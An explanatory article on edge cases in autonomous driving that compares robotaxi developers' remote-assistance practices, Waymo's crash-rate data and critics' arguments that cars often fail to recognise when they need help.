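# Edge cases in autonomous driving: when the car knows it needs help and when it does not

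## How driverless cars ask for help, and the two kinds of edge case

In a driverless car, an automated driving system (ADS) made up of hardware and software does all the driving. Companies such as Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China run these cars on public roads. Occasionally a car meets something it cannot handle, such as unannounced roadworks, a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, or a flooded street. The system may detect that it is in difficulty, slow down or stop, and send a message to a person in a remote centre, who looks through the car's cameras and answers. Or it may detect nothing unusual and drive on, in which case remote staff who wait for a message cannot help because they never receive one.

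### The driving loop and its limits

Engineers usually describe an ADS as a loop of sensing, planning and acting. The sensing stage turns raw data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a model of the surroundings. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) suggest that, for an emergency braking system, this model might hold the position, bounding box and motion vector of every nearby car or cyclist. The system then predicts how these objects will move over the next few seconds, for example that a cyclist will probably keep straight on or that a van will probably pull out. The planning stage uses these predictions to choose a path and a speed, and the acting stage carries out the plan by steering, braking and accelerating. The loop repeats many times a second. Developers commonly train neural networks for sensing and write more conventional software for planning, although some systems use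 a single network to go from camera image to steering command, which is called end-to-end learning.

In the staged design, the planner works only from the model of the street. If a pedestrian is missing from the model, nothing in the planner's input would cause it to brake or register uncertainty. In its definitions, ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's (2022) standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, describes the perceived scene as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth", for human drivers as well as automated systems.

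Developers design an ADS for a limited set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). Most of this vocabulary comes from the engineering association SAE, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that drives only inside a particular military base, by daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. A robotaxi needs a far larger ODD, which exposes it to more surprises. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that nobody can specify an ODD completely, since anything physically possible can happen. For example, a cyclist may turn up on a motorway even though the law forbids it.

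SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 4, the level of today's robotaxis, the ADS does all the driving within its ODD and must also bring the car to safety by itself when it can no longer continue. The state it aims for is the minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash. The car may pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on, or it may just stop in its lane. (The word is "minimal", and a stationary car in a live lane still carries some risk.)

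SAE names two triggers for this manoeuvre, a failure that affects the driving and an exit from the ODD. ISO adds the *detection* of a weakness in the system's design or performance and the *detection* of potentially hazardous behaviour. SAE also has the ADS decide when a temporary change, such as bad weather or obscured lane lines, calls for such a response, and at Levels 3 to 5 the ADS monitors its own performance. A separate vehicle function may stop the car if a catastrophic event disables the ADS completely, but that function does not respond when a working ADS has misread the road.

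### Remote assistance, remote driving and supervision

A car that has stopped safely is still in the road, often with a passenger inside, and somebody has to get it moving. In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps doing all the driving. In one SAE example, a car meets unannounced roadworks and reports that it cannot get past. The assistant supplies a new path around the site, and the ADS drives it. In another, the ADS detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and stops. The assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the ADS that it can carry on.

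In both examples, the car starts the exchange. SAE calls remote assistance "event-driven", meaning that it begins when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. In its best practice, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), an industry group, calls the conditions that prompt a request "triggers", meaning circumstances that exceed the design capabilities of the ADS. Britain's national standards body, BSI (2023), adapts SAE's definition and states that remote assistance does not include "any immediate safety critical interventions". On these definitions, the assistant's job is to help a car that has already made itself reasonably safe. Responsibility for rescuing the car from a danger it has overlooked falls to someone else, or to no one.

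Remote driving is a different activity. Here the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time and may overrule the ADS. SAE's example is a delivery vehicle that has parked itself after a failure and that a remote driver then brings back to its yard. Between advice and full control lie several intermediate designs. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, compare six of them:

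- in direct control, the operator uses a steering wheel and pedals, and delays or lost data on the network immediately affect the driving;
- in shared control, software checks the operator's commands and overrides those that would, for instance, cause a collision;
- in trajectory guidance, the operator draws the trajectory and the car follows it;
- in waypoint guidance, the operator sets points along the way and the ADS works out the trajectory between them;
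- in collaborative planning, the ADS proposes paths and the operator chooses one;
- in perception modification, the operator corrects the car's model of its surroundings, for example by removing an obstacle that is not there.

Brecht and colleagues count the last three as remote assistance. All six apply once the ADS has disengaged or reached the limits of its ODD. To find out what the operator would have to deal with, they used an analysis of the disengagement reports that companies filed in California between December 2020 and November 2021. That analysis attributed 708 of 2,629 disengagements to object detection and 669 to path planning. The count covers only disengagements, so it omits any hazard that the car drove past without anyone noticing.

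Under continuous supervision, a person watches all the time and may step in without being asked. SAE uses the verb "supervise" only for the driver of a car with Level 1 or Level 2 features. For example, the driver might notice that the adaptive cruise control is following too closely in a bend, and brake. The safety driver in a test car does much the same for a more capable system, and a remote person could in principle do it over a video link.

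SAE distinguishes between monitoring and receptivity for users of Level 3 cars, who may look away from the road but must respond to an alert. In its comparison, someone who becomes aware of a fire alarm may not have been monitoring it, only receptive to it. The distinction fits the remote centre just as well, where an assistant is receptive and a supervisor monitors, so only the supervisor has a chance of noticing a danger that has not set off an alarm.

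People often use "teleoperation" to cover remote assistance, remote driving and remote supervision. SAE avoids the word because writers define it inconsistently, and some use it only for remote driving.

### What makes something an edge case

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Phil Koopman proposes that, for the safety of driverless cars, an edge case is anything missing or under-represented in the data used to train the system, regardless of how odd people find it. In arguments about robotaxi mishaps, the term tends to mean a freak event, and companies sometimes use it as an excuse. Under Koopman's definition, even common objects can be edge cases. Heavy parkas may be one if the developers collected their data in summer, as may high-visibility vests if the test cars avoided building sites.

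Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, explains the idea with a chart on which every training example is a dot. The dots form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days, and the system has to learn from them something like how slippery the road is or how fast it may go. A new situation that falls inside a cluster resembles the training data, so the system will presumably handle it properly.

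The system may then meet two new points. Point A lies between the clusters and might be a damp road without puddles after the rain has stopped. The system has no examples of this, so it may treat the road as entirely dry or entirely wet, more or less arbitrarily. Point B lies far outside both clusters and might be a frozen or flooded road, which the training data give the system no basis for handling. Engineers call A and B out-of-distribution inputs because they are unlike the data the model learned from. The two points need somewhat different fixes. Point A may need an in-between response, or it may belong to a whole cluster of damp roads that nobody sampled, while point B needs data on a new kind of situation.

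A real system has many more than two dimensions, and the chart doesn't show that a scene can combine familiar elements in a new way. Koopman's example is a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any decent training set contains. Two nearly identical images of them can call for quite different behaviour. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow".

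More data helps, but Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a training set is necessarily incomplete, and that even a representative one may contain too few safety-critical cases because they are rarer. Koopman expects the distribution of such events to have a heavy tail, with so many different rare events that together they account for a large share of the risk.

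Koopman perhaps extends the definition further than he needs to. He argues that a driving mistake shows by definition that the car had met an edge case, unless some equipment was defective. That makes "edge case" almost a synonym for "mistake" and rules out the possibility that a system could err on something its training covered well. Koopman acknowledges that some will object. The narrower part of his definition, that edge cases are absent or scarce in the training data, does not depend on this argument. It also differs from the usage of Rueß and Burton, who use the term for conditions that were previously unknown or even unknowable. Rain counts as an edge case under Koopman's definition if the developers trained the car only in sunshine, but it never would under Rueß and Burton's, because everybody knows about rain.

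### Whether the car registers the problem

The car isn't told whether an input is point A or point B, so neither definition determines what the car will do next. Koopman observes that a human driver who meets something new often senses that something is off and slows down to buy time. A trained model may respond to an unfamiliar input with low confidence, but because such models tend towards overconfidence, it may also be about as confident as usual.

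Whether the ADS would mishandle a situation by simply driving on is therefore a separate question from whether it registers a problem in time. The ADS "registers" a problem when some internal quantity, such as a low confidence score for an object ahead, changes what the car does. The common shorthand that a car "knows" it needs help means the same thing, and neither word implies awareness.

| | The ADS registers that it is unsure | The ADS registers nothing unusual |
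|---|---|---|
| **It would mishandle the situation by driving on** | **Known-uncertain case, help needed.** Unannounced roadworks block the lane. The car stops and asks for a way round. | **Unrecognised case.** A pedestrian in a yellow raincoat steps out. The car does not detect a person and keeps its speed. |
| **It would handle the situation correctly** | **Known-uncertain case, help not needed.** An empty bag lies in the lane. The car could drive over it but stops and asks. | **Ordinary driving.** The light turns red. The car stops, and goes on green. |

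Stopping for the empty bag delays the passenger, costs the company some wages, and may hold up the traffic behind. Overlooking the raincoat can kill someone. A designer who lowers the threshold for asking for help will get more stops for bags, in the hope of fewer overlooked raincoats. This can help only if the car registers some doubt about the raincoat.

A car can fail to recognise an edge case in two ways. The danger may be missing from its model of its surroundings, as when a pedestrian is in front of the camera but the software reports no object, or none worth braking for. Or the car may detect something and misjudge it. For example, it may treat a road worker's handheld stop sign as a fixed one, wait a moment, and drive into oncoming traffic in a one-lane roadworks section. It may also label an object correctly but mispredict its movement, such as by predicting that a child at the kerb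 will stand still. ISO makes a similar division in its list of what causes hazardous behaviour in systems without faults, which includes inability to perceive the environment correctly and unexpected behaviour due to the decision-making algorithm.

A crash investigator can find a misjudged object in the car's own record, with the wrong label or forecast attached. If the car never perceived the object, the record does not include it, and the investigator has to go back to the raw video. A yellow raincoat can cause either failure. Koopman describes a system that concludes anything yellow must be a road sign because its training data lacks yellow raincoats. That system would record a person in a yellow raincoat as a road sign.

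The border between unrecognised and known-uncertain cases is also blurred, partly because confidence comes in degrees. Suppose the software estimates a 90 per cent probability that a traffic light is green. If the designers require 95 per cent, the car asks a person, and the case is known-uncertain. If they require 85 per cent, the car drives, and the case is unrecognised if the light is actually red.

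Timing also blurs the line between cases the car recognises and cases it does not. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels nearly 280 metres in twenty seconds. If doubt arises two seconds before an impact, only the car's own brakes can help, and the remote centre can do no more than if the car had not recognised the problem. Missed requests therefore include those sent too late as well as those the car should have sent but did not.

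A car can also be unsure about the wrong thing. It may stop at roadworks and ask which side to pass on, but fail to detect the open trench on the side the assistant then picks. The log shows a request and an answer, even though the car never recognised the danger. So whether a car asked for help in an incident is not quite the same as whether it recognised what was about to go wrong.

### Known to whom?

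Readers from safety engineering will think of "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the phrases famous at a news briefing in February 2002, and Rueß and Burton quoted him at the start of *Safe AI* twenty years later. Rumsfeld spoke of what "we" know. In driving, "we" could refer to at least two things, the engineers and the car, and the literature does not always distinguish between them.

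ISO 21448 deals with harm from a car in which nothing has broken. The designers may have left a gap in the specification, or a component may have a technical limit, and a particular circumstance on the road, called the triggering condition, then exposes the weakness. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the engineers know about them. In the chapter titles of the draft version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the known hazardous scenarios are Area 2 and the unknown hazardous ones are Area 3. The other two areas hold the known and unknown scenarios that are not hazardous.

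Engineers have to make the two hazardous areas safe enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), whose title refers to the safety of the intended functionality, describes the goal as minimising the set of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous. Engineers can evaluate each Area 2 risk explicitly. They have no list of what is in Area 3, so they must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. The same paper cautions that the size of each area in the usual diagram represents the number of scenarios, not the risk. Many odd but harmless-looking scenarios may matter less than one hazard that occurs every week.

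"Known" here refers to what people know in advance, not to what the software registers while the car is moving. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the criterion as the *a priori* knowledge one may have that a scenario will occur in operation. ISO notes that a weakness can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle", which describes the state of an engineering project.

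The yellow raincoat shows that developers can know about a hazard that the car still fails to recognize. Koopman's own team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers hadn't trained it in rain or construction zones. The discovery moved the hazard from Area 3 to Area 2, but a car running the same software would still have missed a person in yellow and had no more reason to ask for help than before. The system itself has to change, and attempts to change it can fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

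Conversely, a car may come upon an object that no engineer imagined, detect only that something large is blocking the lane, and stop. If it stops safely, it has not behaved hazardously, so the scenario falls outside both hazardous areas even though nobody knew of it. Well-placed doubt appeals to designers because it can help a car handle situations that nobody foresaw.

"Unknown" has two further meanings. Marko and colleagues call a scenario unknown if it can happen in reality and nobody has tested the vehicle against it. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs from outside the training distribution as its example of the standard's unsafe and unknown situations, so the term there refers to what a data set contains rather than what engineers know. The meanings overlap in practice, because a situation that nobody thought of will usually be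 missing from the tests and the training data too. But the damp road in Koopman's picture is familiar to every engineer and still absent from the training data, and one cannot tell from either fact whether the car would slow down on reaching it.

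## The developers' view: the car asks when unsure and stays responsible for safety

The companies that run driverless cars limit their remote staff to answering the car's questions and hold the automated driving system (ADS) responsible for safety throughout. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies to describe these arrangements. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) likens the job at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher who advises a human driver. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers in his letter because they follow a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents only answer questions.

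Waymo's chief safety officer testified to a Senate committee in the same month. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) recalls that three people contacted him after the testimony, all pleased that Waymo had been caught out. The companies treat remote assistance as an ordinary part of the design, and their letters and public explanations largely agree on how it works.

### One request from start to finish

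Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car has detected the cones but cannot tell which lane they close, so it asks a remote agent. According to McNamara, a car may ask for more context even when it could confidently proceed. Other requests come from cars that are stuck. Motional's *Smart Choices*, an explainer from another American robotaxi developer, mentions a blocked sensor and a street where the only way forward would break a traffic rule, such as by crossing a lane divider. Zoox, a third robotaxi company, tells Markey that its agents monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request.

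A car's behavior while it waits for a reply depends on the situation. Waymo's cars keep driving themselves and trying to resolve the problem. According to McNamara, they resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies, although the average reply takes only seconds. Motional's cars usually request help after a controlled stop, when they are stationary or moving very slowly.

Waymo's cars also stay stopped while they wait for answers to some questions. They treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but they may ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that the cars then wait for the answer. The answer usually comes promptly, but during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars sent so many requests that replies slowed down, and some cars remained stopped at junctions.

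The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has perceived, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. Zoox also shows its agents what the car hears and what it plans to do next. Having the video as well as the car's own picture gives an attentive agent some chance of noticing a hazard the car did not ask about. If the software has missed an open trench, for example, the trench will be absent from the picture but may be plain to see on camera.

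In the simplest case, the agent answers the car's question, such as which lane the cones close. Waymo's agents can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for it to consider. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request, and the agent approves or replaces it. In a congested pick-up area, for example, the agent might suggest that the car change lanes twice in a row to get past the blockage instead of waiting for it to clear.

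Tesla, which also replied to Markey, goes further by letting its operators drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo can prompt a stopped car to move from the lane of a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had never done so outside training.

The ADS then decides whether and when to follow the advice. McNamara points to a video in which a car delays taking an agent's suggested path because it has detected a cyclist about to enter that path. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes rejoining the lane, and the car does so. Motional's cars also check the scene again before they move, since a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb while the agent was drawing the path. They reject suggestions that break driving rules, such as mounting a kerb or cutting across a car park. Zoox argues that out-of-date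 video is no great danger because the car would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality.

All seven companies give some version of this assurance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on their replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, casts doubt on it because a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. The assurance is most convincing for obstacles. A car that has detected a cyclist can use that detection to reject a path through the cyclist. It has much less basis for rejecting an agent's answer to a question it could not resolve itself, such as which lane is closed, because it has to check the answer with the same perception that was not enough to resolve the question.

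If the advice works, the agent returns to a common pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car. If it doesn't, the company may have to send someone to fetch the vehicle. Motional also keeps the path the agent drew and what the car perceived at the time as training data. It reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by March 2026, after the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These percentages show that the mix of requests changed, but not whether the number of requests fell, because none of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars ask for help.

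### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The 70 include an Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, which deals with collisions, the police and towing.

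The fleet was then driving more than four million miles and giving more than 400,000 rides a week, which puts a rough limit on how much human attention the cars could have received. Spread evenly over the week, that is about 340 miles of driving and 34 rides for each hour an agent spends on duty. Even if the agents did nothing except answer requests, they could spend no more than about two minutes on the average ride, so the remote staff are not what keeps the cars from hitting things for the rest of it.

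Such thin staffing works only while requests arrive at roughly the usual rate. Zoox says it tracks how busy its agents are in real time and, if necessary, will bring in more agents, move work to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Since the San Francisco power cut, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights.

### Keeping trips moving

Developers say that remote assistance exists to keep trips moving, and that the onboard system is always responsible for avoiding collisions. McNamara writes that requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance". Motional describes its service as support "rather than as a substitute for autonomy capability or as a failsafe". Aurora has made this principle a safety requirement. An unanswered request, whatever the reason, should not affect the truck's safety, and the ADS would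 carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

Developers have good engineering reasons for dividing the work this way. Remote answers come too slowly to prevent most collisions, and a car that relied on them would be in danger whenever the connection dropped. The division also makes clear who has to correct a driving mistake.

On this view, an unrecognised case is a driving error rather than a failure of the remote centre. If a car overlooks the pedestrian in the yellow raincoat, the centre does nothing, as its designers intended. The remedy is to improve the driving software's perception, test it more and set stricter conditions for releasing new versions. Waymo says that it judges every candidate release against acceptance criteria before the software drives without a person at the wheel. In a separate study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers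 in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the Waymo system in a driver's place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Those crashes all began with human mistakes, so they are a poor guide to mistakes that only software would make.

Motional argues for putting cars on the road before they can handle every rare situation. A developer may struggle to collect enough real examples of something a car might meet once a year, such as a mattress blocking a lane after falling off a truck. Motional compares such cases to the last drops of juice in an orange, which probably aren't worth the effort of squeezing out, and proposes that a remote person handle them. This is sensible if the car detects the mattress and stops. If the car overlooks the mattress, it won't ask the remote person for help,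 and the developer has already decided that the case was too rare to train for.

The companies sometimes claim that remote assistance improves safety as well as convenience. McNamara calls the car's practice of asking even when it could proceed "a helpful safety redundancy", and Waymo elsewhere partly credits remote assistance for its safe expansion. Both statements are compatible with the narrower claim, because when the car asks for confirmation at a dark junction, the answer may well prevent a crash.

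### Crash rates against human drivers

If the car alone is responsible for avoiding collisions, its developers need to show that it does this well. Waymo publishes its mileage, which allows a comparison with human drivers. Its Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, under its Standing General Order. The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on the same types of road in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Both sets of data exclude freeways. Since crashes are more frequent in dense districts, Waymo's researchers weight the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They count crashes regardless of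 who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo's figures imply 3 crashes with serious injury or death, against about 58 expected at the human benchmark rate; 183 with any injury, against about 1,024; and 80 with an airbag deployment, against about 437. The intervals in the table were calculated from these counts with the exact Poisson method, a standard way of allowing for chance in counts of rare events. They do not include uncertainty in the human rate. Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to allow for the 32 per cent that NHTSA estimates go unreported to the police. Without this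 adjustment, the reduction in these crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against an expected 404, and in 7 with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The reduction was only about half for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

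Waymo's researchers describe the method in peer-reviewed papers. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and again found the largest reduction at junctions.

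Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims. The first, which has passed peer review, covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 per cent fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury. The second covered 25.3 million miles and found reductions of 88 per cent for property damage and 92 per cent for bodily injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore cannot explain much of the difference. Liability claims also tend to involve crashes for which the driver may have to pay, so they come closer to measuring driving errors.

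Waymo carried out or took part in all of these studies, but it publishes the crash list, mileage and benchmark data so others can repeat the calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage data and covers every company that files reports. Its results for junction and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as those of the Waymo studies, but this method cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

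Neither Zoox nor Motional gives a crash rate in its letter. Motional says its remote staff have played no part in any crash or near miss. But Markey's office notes that Motional's cars typically run with a human supervisor on board.

### Which mistakes a crash rate counts

An overall crash rate includes unrecognised cases. If a car hits a pedestrian it never detected, the collision is counted, and nobody has to establish whether the car registered any doubt. The total is therefore an upper limit on crashes that begin with an unrecognised case, at least for collisions that involve the car itself. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes of all kinds per million miles, many of them presumably caused by other drivers, so injury crashes that begin with an unrecognised case cannot be more frequent than that.

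Waymo makes a similar argument about difficult situations in general. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly encounter pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. Their crash rates would be higher if they could not handle these situations. The argument is hard to fault for hazards that are common and injure people. It applies to the cars and the remote staff together, since the 271 million miles include every time an agent helped.

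The argument is much weaker for events that are very rare and very severe. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to establish a difference from human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, over some 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, one would expect only three or four deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles. Even if a kind of disaster had never happened in those miles, its true rate could be as high as one in 90 million miles, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that upper limit, a fleet that drives four million miles a week would have such a disaster about every five months.

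The average also hides differences between conditions and between software versions. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, so older miles would dilute the effect of a fault new to the latest release. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars have driven only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped, and the cities in the comparison get little or no snow.

Many driving mistakes don't cause a crash, so they are never counted. A car that drives into a closed road, or narrowly misses a cyclist it hasn't detected, adds miles without adding a crash, which very slightly lowers the crash rate. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the way police data list vehicles. If one of its cars pulled out and another driver swerved into a lamp post to avoid it, the comparison would omit that crash.

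## The critics' view: the danger lies in the requests that are never sent

Phil Koopman and Missy Cummings, two of the best-known critics of the robotaxi companies, worry that the cars are poor at detecting their own limits. A backstop that waits for the car's request fails when the car doesn't detect that it needs help. Neither critic is asking the companies to give up remote assistance. Koopman doubts that robotaxis could operate without it except under tight restrictions, and Cummings has spent much of her career on making remote operation work better.

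Koopman makes the argument most directly in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), which sets out five challenges for the industry. The first is to detect, with extreme reliability, situations that the training did not cover. He mentions two companies whose cars drove into freshly poured concrete because the markings around it were not close enough to the training data, though he does not say whether either car had asked for help. A car also needs this ability to stay inside its operational design domain (ODD), because if it does not detect floodwater, it will not detect that it has left its ODD. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that in aviation the pilot is responsible for staying out of extreme weather, whereas a driverless car must by default enforce its own limits.

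Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, divides human reasoning into two kinds in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021). Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture from sensor data, while top-down reasoning fills the gaps from experience and expectation. Drivers use top-down reasoning to infer where lane lines run under patchy snow. Cummings argues that machine learning does only bottom-up reasoning, which is often enough on a clear, well-marked road but not when uncertainty grows quickly.

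Koopman tells a story that shows what top-down reasoning can contribute. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, and slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he could not see. If he had driven between them, he would have snagged the leash. Although a person and a dog are familiar objects, he had doubts because he expected dogs to stand differently.

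Cummings went further in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), writing that large language models cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough and that self-driving cars routinely show the same problem. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a car with no such ability would never ask which lane the cones close. It is harder to say what share of its mistakes a car can flag.

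### Four conditions for safe remote assistance

According to Koopman, the safety of a robotaxi with remote assistance depends on getting four things right:

1. The car knows when to ask for help.
2. The agent understands the scene, which may mean looking back at what led up to it. A person lying on the ground may have tripped, or the car may have hit them. The car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier.
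3. The agent has enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem.
4. The agent makes the right decision. If the car asks whether a light is red and the agent wrongly answers that it is green, the car has no good way of finding out in time.

The last three conditions matter only once a request has arrived. If the car does not recognise that it needs help, even a skilled agent in a well-staffed centre can do nothing. Cummings says in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that remote operators are "babysitting" today's self-driving cars, but unlike these operators, a babysitter is expected to notice trouble without being called.

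Most public criticism of remote assistance concerns the last three conditions. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) summarises five lessons that Cummings draws from military drones, covering communication delays, confusing controls, operator workload, training and planning for lost contact. All five could improve how a request is handled, but none would help when the car fails to send one.

The first condition also requires the car to act before it asks for help. In Koopman's slides for *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), the car first detects the edge case and reduces the risk. He estimates that someone who joins in the middle of an emergency may need 45 seconds or a minute to react, so the car has to stabilise itself before then.

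Uncertainty can also make a car do the wrong thing. In June 2022 a car belonging to Cruise, an American robotaxi company that has since closed, began a left turn that it could have completed, then braked to a halt in the middle of the junction. According to Cummings, it had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, which was physically impossible at that car's speed. The oncoming car hit it, and passengers in both were injured. She does not mention a request for help, and no agent could have answered one in time. In another Cruise crash, the car sent an alert but began to pull over without waiting for a reply, and dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath.

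Koopman writes that "in a very real sense" every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of the four conditions. This is true almost by definition, because one can describe any driving mistake as a failure to ask for help in time. Evidence could support or refute Koopman's more modest claim that many incidents occur because the car did not detect that it was time to ask.

### Why the misreading and the missed request go together

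Engineers often add a second safeguard against a failure and estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the two failure probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a perception system misreads one pedestrian in 10,000, and that its confidence check fails to flag one difficult scene in 100. Multiplying gives one unflagged misreading per million pedestrians. This estimate is valid only if the check works as well when the system has misread a pedestrian as it does in difficult scenes generally.

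The two failures are probably not independent, because the model that misreads the scene also supplies the confidence score that determines whether the car asks for help, and it learned to do both from the same data. If that data included no yellow raincoats and the model classifies anything yellow as a road sign, it will label a person in a yellow raincoat "road sign" with high confidence, and the car will not ask. The wrong label and the unwarranted confidence come from the same gap in the data, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. If the check fails for half of all misread pedestrians, there will be one unflagged misreading per 20,000 pedestrians, fifty times as many as the multiplication gave.

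Extra sensors do not necessarily solve this. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cummings, a faulty model used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the rear would be, and rejected data from the laser scanner, which had detected the bus correctly. In Koopman and Widen's account of the same fault, the tracking system followed the front half of the bus and ignored the back half. The scanner worked independently of the faulty model, but the model determined whether the car used the scanner's data. Neither account mentions a request for help before the impact.

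Cummings suggests a way around the problem for hazards that engineers already know about. She told the journalist Krietzberg that computer vision struggles with rotating lights, such as those on fire engines, and that nobody knows how to fix this. A car could still recognise the fire engine, or pick up a signal from it, and pull over until it has gone. The car would not need to doubt what it sees to follow this rule. But somebody has to think of the hazard beforehand, and Cummings also wants systems that can predict when a car has entered a situation nobody anticipated.

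### How much risk remains

A short formula shows how much protection a backstop of this kind can give. Let λ be the number of situations per million miles that the car would mishandle by driving on. Let d be the detection rate, the share of those situations that it flags in time, and r the share of the resulting requests that end safely. The car flags λd situations, and the agents resolve λdr of them safely. The rest go wrong:

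residual rate = λ − λdr = λ(1 − d·r)

The residual consists of λ(1 − d) situations in which the car never requests help and λd(1 − r) in which it does but the request ends badly. The figures in the table are illustrative because no company has published its own.

| Per million miles, with λ = 10 | d | r | Never flagged | Flagged, but ends badly | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
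| Perfect agents | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Better detection | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 | about 0.60 |
| Perfect detection | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

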